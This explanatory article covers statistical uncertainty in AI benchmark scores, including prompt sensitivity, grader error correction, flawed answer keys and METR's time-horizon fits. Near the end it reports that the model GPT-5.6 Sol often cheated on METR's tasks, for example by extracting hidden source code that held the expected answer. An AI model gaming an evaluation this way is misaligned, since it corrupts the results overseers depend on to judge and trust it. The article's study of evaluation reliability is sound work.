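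Results were better on MMLU, where a program compares each answer with a key. Messing tested three systems on 200 questions. The usual standard errors were 57% smaller than the corrected ones, but the intervals still covered each system's overall average 93% of the time. Prompt wording made up 0.5% of the variance of a mark, which Messing calls negligible. Another 1.5% came from prompts that suited one system better than another. Together, the two parts give a single system's score a standard deviation of about 5 points, more than the usual standard error on 200 questions. The effect was small for two of the three systems and larger for the third.

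### Using a pilot study to divide the budget

An evaluator can't choose how many questions, prompts and graders to use without knowing the size of each term, and a single run with one prompt and one grader provides no estimate of the terms it omits. Messing recommends a pilot with at least 30 questions, three prompts and five repetitions of each combination. The evaluator fits a mixed model to the marks to estimate the variance from each source. They put these estimates into the formula, try different values of N, V and M, and choose the design with the smallest variance within the budget.

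Doubling the number of safety items was projected to cut the variance of the average by 38.7%, while five more repetitions would cut it by less than 0.1%. Using one grader instead of three would increase the variance by 106%.

The best design also depends on how prompts are assigned to questions. Take the earlier example again, ignore interactions and randomness in the answers, and suppose the evaluator can afford 1,000 answers:

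- 1,000 questions with one prompt give a standard error of 2.4 points.
- 200 questions, each asked under five prompts, give 3.0 points.
- 1,000 questions, with each of five prompts used for 200 of them, give 1.5 points.

The last design needs no more model runs than the first, because each question is paired with only one prompt, yet the average still covers all five prompts. The pilot should still use the same questions with every prompt, to separate the effect of a prompt from the difficulty of its questions.

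Messing tested the approach on the ideology data by taking a subset of 30 items and three wordings, a pilot that would cost $16. The projected variance of the full design was within 5.8% of the actual value for pairwise comparisons of responses, but 25.5% too low for ratings from 1 to 5. Both pilots ranked the main sources of variance correctly. They came from the same data as the full study, so this was an easier test than predicting the variance in a new study.

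Three prompts are enough to show that wording matters, but they give a poor estimate of how much. In Messing's simulations with about three prompts, 95% intervals from the formula covered the true value only 80 to 90% of the time, and a bootstrap based on the fitted model corrected this. An evaluator who estimates the standard deviation directly from the average scores of three prompts needs a multiplier of 4.3, not 1.96, for a 95% interval.

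### How sensitive are systems to wording?

The best-known evidence comes from older models. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the formatting of prompts, such as the capitalisation of labels, the spacing and punctuation between fields, and the numbering of options. In the most extreme case, the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B on one task differed by 76 points between two equivalent formats. Across 53 tasks, with ten random formats for each, the median difference between the best and worst format was 7.5 points. If accuracy were normally distributed across formats, a 7.5-point range over ten formats would imply a standard deviation of about 2.4 points, close to the 2 points in the example above.

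Comparing two models on the same prompt doesn't necessarily remove the effect of its format. If a format raises both scores equally, its effect cancels in the difference, but Sclar and colleagues found that how well a format worked for one model was only weakly correlated with how well it worked for another. When one of two LLaMA-2 models led by at least 2 points under one format, there was a 14% chance that it trailed by at least 2 points under another. In 76% of these reversals, both results were statistically significant in a paired test on 1,000 questions. The test accounted for chance in the selection of questions, but not for the choice of format.

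Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of this sensitivity comes from the scoring method. Many evaluations search the answer for an exact string or check the option to which the model assigns the highest probability. Both methods can mark a model wrong even when it would give the correct answer in different words. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points, when they scored it by the probabilities of the options. When the model wrote an answer and a second language model compared it with the answer key, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. The average correlation between the rankings of four open models under different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

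On a mathematics benchmark, a program that recognised equivalent expressions gave rankings about as stable as those from a language model, so reliable marking doesn't require a language model.

This is strong evidence that poor marking can look like sensitivity to prompts, but weaker evidence that the earlier findings were mostly wrong. Sclar and colleagues scored their main results by the probabilities of the options, so the criticism applies to them, but Hua and colleagues used newer models and different tasks and did not repeat the original experiment. Letting a model write its answer changes the behaviour under test as well as the marking. A company whose software can only read answers in one format also has good reason to count a badly formatted answer as wrong.

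People also checked the answers of one model per benchmark under all 12 templates. On 27% of the questions, the model answered correctly under some templates and wrongly under others. On GPQA-Diamond, this happened for nearly half of the questions. So wording changes answers to individual questions even when the average score hardly moves.

In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in tool use. They gave three models 150 tasks that required a correctly written call to a software function, and made four neutral changes to the prompt, such as removing extra spaces or adding a general instruction to use the tools. Each model's average accuracy stayed within a range of about 2 points, but the changes altered which tasks the models got right. In the variance formula, this means the question × prompt term is large and the prompt term is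 small. The question × prompt term shrinks as the evaluator adds questions, so the average can be reliable even when the result on a single task isn't.

A prompt standard deviation of 2 points may therefore be too high for recent systems whose answers are marked carefully. On ARC-Challenge, most of the models that Hua and colleagues tested had a prompt standard deviation between 0.4 and 1.1 points. If it were 0.5 points in the example above, the usual interval would cover the true score almost 95% of the time with 200 questions, but still only about 67% of the time with 20,000.

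### When to report a range

The formula treats the prompts as random draws from a population, but an evaluator typically writes a prompt, fixes whatever goes wrong, and keeps the version that works. Messing used the original prompt and a language model's paraphrases of it, and treats the resulting estimate as a lower bound because such paraphrases may resemble one another more than prompts written by different researchers. Sclar and colleagues defined a population of equivalent formats using a set of rules, and sampled from it. A standard error from such a sample is valid for formats that follow those rules, but it doesn't cover changes in wording.

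The prompts an evaluation should cover depend on the claim its score is meant to support. If a company always uses its product with one fixed prompt, that prompt is part of the system and there is no prompt variance to report. If thousands of customers write their own prompts, the relevant score is the average over those prompts, which the evaluator could estimate from a random sample of usage records.

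Graders are harder to treat as a sample because an evaluator usually picks two or three well-known models, with no obvious population behind them. Messing therefore treats the grader and the temperature as deliberate choices whose effects the evaluator should report alongside the score. In the pairwise version of the ideology study, for example, Claude Haiku chose the response labelled A in 5 to 15% of comparisons across the different wordings and temperatures, GPT-4o in 22 to 34%, and Gemini in 55 to 71%. A standard error around the overall average of 34% would suggest that the graders were measuring a common value imprecisely, when their answers were incompatible. Messing left this version out of the coverage test and recommends finding out what is wrong with the grading.

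In such cases the evaluator should report the score from each grader, or at least the lowest and highest. Sclar and colleagues likewise recommend reporting the range of accuracy over plausible prompt formats. A range describes only the options tried, not a wider population, and it shows whether a conclusion depends on one choice. But it has no stated coverage, and it tends to widen as the evaluator tries more options. For normally distributed scores, the expected range is 1.7 standard deviations with three prompts and 3.1 with ten. Readers can therefore interpret a range only if the evaluator also states how many options they tried and how they chose them.

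### Variation at temperature zero

A language model can answer the same prompt differently even at temperature zero, where it always picks the most likely next token (a word or part of a word). Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) cites studies that trace variation at temperature zero to such rounding, the hardware, and the number of requests a provider processes together. If two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards may differ.

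Rerunning the same model changes its score only slightly on short tasks. Chen and colleagues ran their 150 tasks ten times at temperature zero, and only one, three or four tasks, depending on the model, changed between right and wrong. The difference between two runs of the same model had a standard deviation of 0.3 to 1.1 points.

Coding agents make many more choices in each task, and their scores seem to vary more. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports a standard deviation above 1.5 points at temperature zero, caused by the computing infrastructure. It also describes a system whose apparent advantage came from a single unusually low baseline score and disappeared when the runs were repeated.

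Sometimes the grader adds noise. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), agents try to make programs run faster, and the grader times the results. Regrading the same submissions gave standard deviations of 1.45 and 1.57 points for two agents' scores. Across three independent runs of each agent, the standard deviations were 2.5 and 4.4 points. If the two kinds of error are independent, grading noise explains about a third of the variance between runs for the first agent and an eighth for the second, although standard deviations from three runs are imprecise. The paper concludes that differences of a few points between single runs do not establish a ranking of agents.

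Rounding differences that change from one request to the next are part of the remaining randomness in the formula. Their effect on the score shrinks as the evaluator adds questions, and the usual standard error includes it. But the precision of the arithmetic, the serving software or a time limit on a slow machine can stay the same for a whole run. These behave like the choice of prompt, so an evaluator has to repeat the test on a different set-up to measure their effect. Messing cites work by Yuan and colleagues in which numerical precision, batch size and hardware changed accuracy by up to 9%, and asks evaluators to report their precision, serving software and batch size.

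## How do mistakes by the grader and in the answer key carry through to the score?

Comparing graders shows how much they disagree, but not which is right. To find that out, people have to mark some of the same answers. Their marks give each grader's sensitivity (the share of right answers it passes) and specificity (the share of wrong answers it fails).

Suppose a language model graded the invented test and passed 160 of the 200 answers. On a separate set of answers that people had marked, it passed 95 of the 100 right answers, a sensitivity of about 0.95, and failed 85 of the 100 wrong ones, a specificity of about 0.85.

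### Correcting the score for known error rates

Let θ be the system's true rate of right answers. The grader passes most of the right answers and a few of the wrong ones, so on average

observed rate = sensitivity · θ + (1 − specificity) · (1 − θ).

Solving for θ, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) does, gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

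θ = (observed rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In the invented case this is 0.65/0.80, or 81.25%. The correction is small because the grader wrongly fails about 4% of all answers and wrongly passes about 3%, so the two kinds of mistake nearly cancel. A weaker system gives more wrong answers for the grader to pass by mistake, so a system with a true rate of 40% would score about 47%.

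### First-order propagation

The corrected rate depends on three uncertain numbers. First-order propagation replaces the formula by its tangent at the estimated values, so that a small error in an input changes the output by the size of the error times the slope. The variance of an output y is then approximately

Var(y) ≈ Σ slopeᵢ² · Var(xᵢ) + 2 · Σ slopeᵢ · slopeⱼ · Cov(xᵢ, xⱼ),

where the second sum runs over all pairs of different inputs. Here the three estimates come from separate sets of answers, so the covariances are zero. Writing J for the denominator of the correction, the slopes are 1/J for the observed rate, −θ/J for the sensitivity and (1 − θ)/J for the specificity.

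| Input | Estimate | Standard error | Slope | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed rate | 80% | 2.8 points | 1.25 | 3.54 points |
| Sensitivity | 95% | 2.2 points | −1.02 | 2.21 points |
| Specificity | 85% | 3.6 points | 0.23 | 0.84 points |

The square root of the sum of the squared contributions gives a standard error of 4.3 points, compared with 2.8 before the correction. The 95% interval widens from ±5.5 points to ±8.3. Specificity is the least precisely known of the three inputs but contributes least to the standard error, because most of the system's answers are right.

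Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the same variance formula with a small-sample adjustment, which would widen the interval in the invented example to ±8.7 points. They tested their interval in simulations with 1,000 graded answers, 200 human labels, and a grader with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. At each of 21 true accuracies, the interval contained the true value in close to 95% of 10,000 repetitions. An interval around the uncorrected score almost never contained the true value, except at a few accuracies, because the grader's bias was usually much larger than the interval.

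### Monte Carlo as a check

First-order propagation can mislead if the formula curves sharply within the range of the errors. Monte Carlo propagation avoids this problem because it uses the formula itself. Its standard reference is JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008). This supplement to the main international guide on measurement uncertainty covers models with any number of inputs and one output.

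For the invented test, the evaluator draws a random number of passes out of 200 with probability 0.80, and random counts out of 100 with probabilities 0.95 and 0.85. They put the three rates into the correction, record the result, and repeat this many thousands of times. The results have a standard deviation of about 4.3 points, and the middle 95% run from about 73% to 90%, which agrees with the first-order calculation.

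The two methods agree because the formula is smooth and the errors are small. The denominator is 0.80 with a standard error of about 0.04, and the curve is nearly a straight line over that range. The formula also has only three inputs, so the evaluator can work out every slope by hand. Neither method tests whether the formula itself is right. A later section covers neural networks, which have far more inputs and a much less regular shape.

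*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied Monte Carlo propagation to real data. A model with a sensitivity of 61/70 and a specificity of 91/94 classified whether pairs drawn from different reviewers of the same scientific paper were similar. Each of the 10,000 rounds involved resampling the 82 papers, drawing new values for the sensitivity and specificity, and applying the correction. Resampling whole papers accounted for correlation between pairs from the same paper, as a clustered standard error does.

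### When the denominator is close to zero

The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, measures how well the grader separates right answers from wrong ones. It is zero if the grader passes both equally often. Every slope has this number in its denominator, so a weak grader magnifies all three errors. The table below assumes a true rate of 80%, 200 graded answers, and 100 labelled answers of each kind.

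| Sensitivity and specificity | Denominator | First-order standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 3.9 points |
| 0.90 | 0.8 | 5.0 points |
| 0.80 | 0.6 | 7.8 points |
| 0.70 | 0.4 | 12.8 points |
| 0.60 | 0.2 | 26.8 points |

At 0.55 the first-order error estimate is 54 points, but it no longer describes the error well because the estimated denominator has about a 9% chance of being zero or negative, and small positive values produce corrected rates far above 100% or below zero. Monte Carlo draws would reveal these problems, which the first-order approximation misses.

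Corrected rates can also be impossible in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating* (2026) used a language model to check whether recommended titles existed in a catalogue. For MovieLens, a film dataset, the specificity was estimated from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of agents that carry out customer transactions, the grader flagged no defects in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23. The correction then gives a defect rate of zero or less, whatever the sensitivity. Because a correction can only rescale the cases that a grader flags, an evaluator whose grader flags none needs human review or a different grader.

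### Using labels from the same test

Human labels are usually the expensive part of an evaluation, so it matters whether they are used to check the grader or to score the test answers directly. In the invented example, the evaluator used 200 labels to measure the grader's error rates, and the corrected score had a standard error of 4.3 points. If people had marked the 200 test answers instead, the standard error would have been 2.8 points, with no grader error to correct. Grading an unlimited number of answers by machine would lower the corrected score's standard error only to 2.4 points.

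Lee and colleagues worked out the condition under which the correction beats human marking with the same number of labels. Suppose the machine-graded test is unlimited, the labelled set is a large random sample, and the grader's sensitivity and specificity are equal. If both are below about 0.854, the correction doesn't help at any true accuracy. If both are 0.9, it helps only when the true accuracy is between 17% and 83%. None of the seven graders they tested on Chatbot Arena, where users choose the better of two answers, met the condition. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, a different benchmark.

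Prediction-powered inference usually makes better use of labels that come from the test itself. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced it in *Science* in 2023 as a general statistical method. For an evaluation score, it has three steps:

1. The grader marks a large number of answers, and the evaluator takes the average mark.
2. People mark a small random sample of the system's answers to the same kind of question. The grader marks that sample too, and the evaluator subtracts the grader's average from the human average.
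3. The evaluator adds this difference, which statisticians call the rectifier, to the average from the first step.

Suppose the grader passes 80% of 10,000 answers. People mark another 200 and judge 163 right, while the grader passes 161 of those 200. The rectifier is +1 point, so the estimate is 81%. On average the grader's bias cancels, however large it is. With N machine-graded answers and n human-labelled ones, the variance of the estimate is

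Var(grader's mark)/N + Var(human mark − grader's mark)/n.

If the grader and the people disagree on 14 of the 200 answers, the standard error is 1.9 points, compared with 2.7 from the 200 human labels alone. It is smaller because the two sets of labels match on the other 186 answers, so the differences between them have a small variance.

A poor grader can make the differences more variable than the human marks. A refinement called PPI++ therefore multiplies the grader's contribution by a weight λ, which *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) writes as

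estimate = human average + λ · (grader's average on the large set − grader's average on the labelled set).

With a weight of λ = 0 the evaluator ignores the grader, and λ = 1 gives the original method. The best weight in the example is about 0.74, which lowers the standard error to 1.8 points. The Rogan–Gladen correction would give a standard error of about 2.3 points from the same data.

The rectifier requires the labelled answers to be a random sample, so that they contain right and wrong answers in about the same proportions as the rest. Lee and colleagues show that the estimate can otherwise be biased. For example, their simulated grader gives an average score of 60% to a system whose true rate is 50%. If the labels come from an easier set with a true rate of 75%, the grader's two kinds of mistake cancel out on that set, so the rectifier is about zero and the estimate stays 10 points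 too high. The Rogan–Gladen correction remains accurate if the grader's sensitivity and specificity are the same on both sets. It is therefore the better choice when the labels come from an older or differently chosen set, while prediction-powered inference is better when they come from a fresh random sample.

Some recent evaluation methods also select which answers people should label. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) cites *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) and *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026).

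### How many human labels can a grader save?

In the example, prediction-powered inference with the best weight gives the precision of about 480 human labels from 200. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that such savings are limited if the grader is no better than the system under test. If ρ is the correlation between human and machine marks, then even with unlimited machine marks, an unbiased method can multiply the effective number of human labels by at most

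1/(1 − ρ²).

They then show that ρ² is at most 0.5 if the grader agrees with people on at least half the answers, but on no more than the share the system gets right. The factor is then at most two, so however many answers the grader marks, the evaluator still needs at least half as many human labels as they would without it.

The condition is harder to meet than it sounds. If a system is right 80% of the time, a grader that passes everything agrees with people on 80% of its answers but provides no information. A better grader with the same 80% agreement might fail every wrong answer and a quarter of the right ones. Its ρ² would be 0.375, so 100 human labels combined with its grades would be as informative as 160 labels alone. No grader with 80% agreement can do better for this system, and the factor of two is a limit approached only as the system's accuracy nears 100%.

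The proof applies when answers are marked right or wrong, labels are drawn at random, and the method treats the grader as a black box. The hypothetical grader can exceed the limit because it agrees with people on 93% of answers, while the system gets only about 82% right. With prediction-powered inference, a grader that makes half as many mistakes as the system could reduce the number of labels needed by up to a factor of four.

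Whether the condition holds depends on the task. If checking an answer is much easier than producing it, as when a program can verify the solution, the grader can be far more reliable than the system. On multiple-choice questions, checking and answering are about equally hard. Dorner and colleagues measured the best possible factor on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a test of chatbots. When the grader gave only right-or-wrong marks, the factor stayed below two, except when leading models of 2024 graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B on MMLU. Letting the grader report a probability raised the factor slightly, and it passed two for one system that was about 5% less accurate than its grader. Dividing the questions into groups and sampling from each rarely raised the factor above two for the strongest systems. These models are old, but the theorem applies to newer ones whenever the same condition holds.

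### Graders that are more accurate for some systems than others

Labels are expensive, so an evaluator may want to measure a grader's error rates once and use them for every system. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* points out that this requires the error rates to be the same for every system. That assumption can fail if a stronger system's wrong answers are more convincing. Suppose the invented grader's specificity is only 0.70 for a second system, and the grader again passes 80% of the answers. The correct accuracy estimate for that system is 76.9%, but the old error rates give 81.25%. More labels from the first system will not reduce this error.

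Correcting two systems' scores with the same error rates also can't fix a wrong ranking. If the grader passes a share p₁ of one system's answers and p₂ of the other's, the corrected rates differ by (p₁ − p₂)/J. As long as J is positive, the system with the higher raw score also has the higher corrected score. If the grader favours one system enough to reverse the true order, the correction keeps the wrong order and widens the apparent gap.

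Dorner and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a weak model's answers serve as the answer key. Suppose each question has two options and the grader answers 80% of the questions correctly. System A gets all of those right and another 5%, while system B gets all of those right and another 10%. A agrees with the grader on 95% of the questions and B on only 90%, so B scores lower even though it is more accurate. Real rankings need not reverse completely, but when Llama 3 70B supplied the key for ten leading models on MMLU, their order changed a great deal, even though the grader was 79% accurate.

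A grader can agree closely with people and still rank two systems in the wrong order. At 95% agreement, it could overrate one system by 5 points and underrate the other by 5, so only a gap of more than 10 points would guarantee the right order.

The safest remedy is to label a random sample of each system's answers. Prediction-powered inference already requires this, but the cost of labelling grows with the number of systems. Lee and colleagues did this for six models on Chatbot Arena. In 95 to 99% of trials, their 95% intervals covered the true rate at which users preferred each model, but the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide. A cheaper option is to test whether the grader's bias differs between systems. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating*, the grader and one of the four systems came from the same company. The grader's net bias was −4.1 points for that system and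 −3.9 for the other three, so there was no sign of favouritism.

A grader's error rates can also vary within a single test. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) offers a version of its method that allows different error rates for different groups of answers. This version also needs more labels, because each group must have enough of them for a precise estimate of its error rates.

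### Wrong answer keys

All these methods treat the human labels as correct, but both human labels and answer keys can be wrong. In the recommender study, people could see the grader's verdict while they labelled, which may have biased their labels towards it and hidden some of its mistakes.

An evaluator can bound the effect without knowing anything about the system or how the questions were chosen. Let gᵢ be the mark that the system received on question i and gᵢ* the mark that it should have received. The error of the score is

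(1/n) · Σ (gᵢ − gᵢ*).

The error in the score is the average of the errors in the individual marks. Each of these is zero where the mark is correct and at most 1 in size where it is wrong, so if a fraction e of the marks are wrong, the score is off by at most e. It is off by the full e only if all the mistakes are complete reversals in the same direction. If, among 200 answers, 8 wrong ones pass and 16 right ones fail, e is 12%, but the score is only 4 percentage points too low because the two kinds of mistake partly cancel.

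OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of this benchmark, which has 500 programming problems from open-source projects and grades each solution by running tests. Engineers examined the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of them, or about 82. About 49 had tests that demanded details of one particular solution. In one of these, the tests imported a function by a name that the problem description never mentioned. Another 26 or so had tests for features that the description had not asked for.

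Those 82 problems are 16.4% of the benchmark. Their flaws make correct solutions fail, which lowers scores. The best score at the time was 80.9%, and correcting the marks on these problems could raise it to at most 97.3%. That possible increase of 16.4 points is almost five times the ±3.4 points that the usual formula gives for 500 questions, and much larger than the 6-point improvement over the preceding six months.

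The actual shift is probably smaller. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. If all 31 are among the 82, the identified flaws can account for at most 51 of the model's wrong marks, which limits the shift to 10.2 points. OpenAI found signs that models had seen some of the problems in training, so those 31 passes may overstate the model's skill.

The 16.4 points limit only the error from flaws that the audit found. The audit did not cover the other 362 problems, which o3 solved consistently. Their tests must therefore accept at least one solution, but they may still reject other correct solutions or accept wrong ones. The 59.4% cannot be applied to the whole benchmark, because the auditors chose problems that a model often failed. Auditing a random sample of the remaining 362 would give an upper confidence limit for the rest. OpenAI has since similarly audited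 SWE-Bench Pro, which it had recommended as a replacement.

FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, had a larger share of errors. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the June 2026 version corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, or 42% in total. Correcting or removing a problem can move the average by at most that problem's share, so a score could change by at most 42 points. In Tier 4, the hardest group, the changes affected 19 of 50 problems, so the bound is 38 points. A month earlier, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* had reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A bound calculated from that provisional count would have been too small.

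The errors mainly lowered scores. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board on the corrected version, while the ranking of models stayed similar. Wrong answers in the key would tend to lower scores, because a system that solves such a problem is marked wrong, while one that makes a mistake is unlikely to arrive at the same wrong answer as the key. Such a key acts as a grader with perfect specificity but low sensitivity.

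Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% on the uncorrected Tier 4. If the grader rejected correct answers to every flawed problem, and these problems were no harder than the others, the sensitivity would be 31/50, or 0.62. The Rogan–Gladen correction would then give an estimate of about 61%. The bound needs neither assumption, but it allows any score up to 76%.

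## How does uncertainty reach measures computed from many scores, such as time horizons?

The Rogan–Gladen correction combines three estimated rates, but some widely quoted measures of AI progress fit a curve to hundreds of success rates. The best known is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task that the agent completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes people. A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, which the agent usually finishes in much less than two hours.

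### From success rates to a horizon

METR computes a horizon in four steps:

1. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks against the clock. The length of a task is the geometric mean of their successful times. If there are no successful times, a researcher estimates the length.
2. The agent attempts each task several times, typically six to eight, and each attempt counts as a success or a failure.
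3. An analyst fits a curve relating the agent's probability of success to the logarithm of task length.
4. The analyst reads off the lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

The curve is logistic. If P is the probability of success, its logit, ln(P/(1 − P)), falls in a straight line as the logarithm of task length rises. Write t for the length of a task, h for the 50% horizon and b for the number of logits by which the curve falls each time the length doubles. Then

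ln(P/(1 − P)) = b · (log₂ h − log₂ t).

This is close to the simple mixed model described earlier, except that human completion times fix the difficulty of each task in advance.

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 4 hours and the slope b is 0.6. A success rate of 80% corresponds to a logit of ln 4, or 1.39, which the curve reaches 2.3 doublings (1.39/0.6) below 4 hours. The 80% horizon is therefore about 48 minutes, a fifth of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found a similar ratio, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% ones. The curve has only two parameters, so the 80% horizon is not an independent measurement, and anything that changes the slope will change it.

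An agent succeeds "half the time" at its time horizon partly because it can do some tasks and not others, and partly because its results vary between attempts at the same task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running list of results, gives the example of a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. More attempts at the same tasks would therefore add little precision to the estimated horizon.

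### Carrying the error through the fit

Suppose first that the slope of the invented agent's curve is known exactly, but its height has a standard error of 0.5 logits. Raising the curve by 0.5 logits moves the crossing point by 0.5/0.6, or 0.83, doublings. The 95% interval extends 1.96 times that far in each direction, which is about 1.6 doublings, or a factor of 3.1. For a horizon of 4 hours, the interval runs from about 1.3 to 12 hours.

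In practice the slope is uncertain too. Let m be the logarithm of task length at the centre of the data, where errors in the height and the slope are roughly independent. First-order propagation then gives

SE(log₂ h) ≈ √(SE(height)² + (log₂ h − m)² · SE(b)²)/b.

The second term grows with the distance between the horizon and the centre of the data. If the slope has a standard error of 0.1 and the horizon is five doublings above the centre, the 95% interval widens from a factor of 3.1 to a factor of 5 in each direction.

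The first-order approximation also starts to become inaccurate at this distance, because the horizon depends on 1/b. The horizon rises by 2.5 doublings if the true slope is 0.4 instead of 0.6, but falls by only 1.25 doublings if the slope is 0.8. An accurate interval should therefore extend further above the estimate than below it.

### METR's bootstrap

METR gets its intervals from a hierarchical bootstrap with 10,000 resamples. It resamples families of similar tasks, then tasks within those families, then attempts, and refits the curve each time.

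METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026 and published the first three results in the table below. These results predate a correction discussed later. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

| System | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Factor below | Factor above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours | 1.6 | 1.7 |
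| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours | 2.4 | 5.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours | 1.9 | 3.4 |

The intervals are nearly symmetrical for o3 and lopsided for the strongest systems, as expected from the formula for the slope. The suite has few tasks that these systems consistently fail, so there is little data to determine where the curve falls. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, only 5 of the 228 tasks last 16 hours or more. If METR resampled tasks one at a time, a resample would typically contain between one and nine of these long tasks. In May 2026, METR added a warning to its list that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

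Adding long tasks reduces the uncertainty. When METR increased the number of tasks of 8 hours or more from 14 to 31, the upper limit on Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

### Errors that resampling does not reveal

A bootstrap repeats the same calculation on different selections of the data. If the curve has the wrong shape or the task lengths are wrong, every repetition contains the same mistake.

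METR found one such mistake in its own software. Until March 2026, the fitting procedure penalized steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too flat. For strong systems, a flatter curve that still fits the success rates in the middle of the data falls to 50% at a longer task length, so their horizons were overestimated. Removing the penalty lowered the estimated 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

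The logistic shape is an assumption. In a post that followed the correction, METR (2026) fitted about a dozen alternatives to the results of Claude Opus 4.6. Reasonable choices changed its 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of 2. Changing every result on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success lowered the 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. A logistic curve steep enough to fit the long tasks predicts almost certain success on very short ones, so a few failures there make the fitted slope shallower and move the 50% crossing to longer tasks.

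Failures on longer tasks can distort the fit in the other direction. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded at nearly 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, yet its estimated horizon was 59 minutes because it failed every task lasting two to four hours, which pulled the whole curve down.

One way to choose between curves is to leave out a family of tasks, fit each curve to the rest, and compare how well the curves predict the missing family. METR found that a logistic curve with a single slope for all models predicted best, although several others, including the original, were nearly as good. This comparison is evidence only about task lengths in the suite, which has no tasks over 30 hours.

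The task lengths are also uncertain. The same METR post estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. Only 5 of the 31 longest tasks have measured human times. Random errors in task length flatten the curve, which tends to raise the 50% horizon of the strongest models and lower 80% horizons generally. The post estimates the size of this effect by adding extra noise to the lengths, measuring the change in horizons, and extrapolating back to zero noise. This reduced the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to about 7.6, but any reduction between 0 and 60% could not be ruled out.

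These alternatives mostly lower the recent 50% horizons but leave them inside the published intervals. The author considers the choice of tasks a larger source of error, and there is good evidence for this. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cuts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a handful of machine-learning tasks. But staying inside the interval is not very reassuring, because if the interval is just wide enough to cover random variation in which tasks were chosen, an additional error from the curve or the task lengths will bring its coverage below 95%.

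A decision about grading can matter more than all of these. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, often cheated on METR's tasks, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) reported three results in June:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
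| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR did not regard any of these as a robust measurement. The three rows measure different things, so averaging them makes little sense. The first counts a cheating attempt as a failure, although the model might have been able to do the task honestly. Discarding the attempts avoids assuming that it could not, but leaves several of the most informative long tasks with no data. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work and 380 times the length of the longest tasks in the suite. It comes from extending the logistic formula beyond those tasks, with almost nothing to check it against.

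### Comparisons between models and growth over time

Errors in the horizons of different models partly cancel in a comparison because the models attempt the same tasks, just as errors in two scores on the same questions do. Kwa and colleagues compared which tasks different models could complete and found an average correlation of about 0.73 between models. If the errors in two horizons had the same correlation, and each horizon had an interval of a factor of two either way, their ratio would be uncertain by a factor of about 1.7, compared with 2.7 if the errors were independent.

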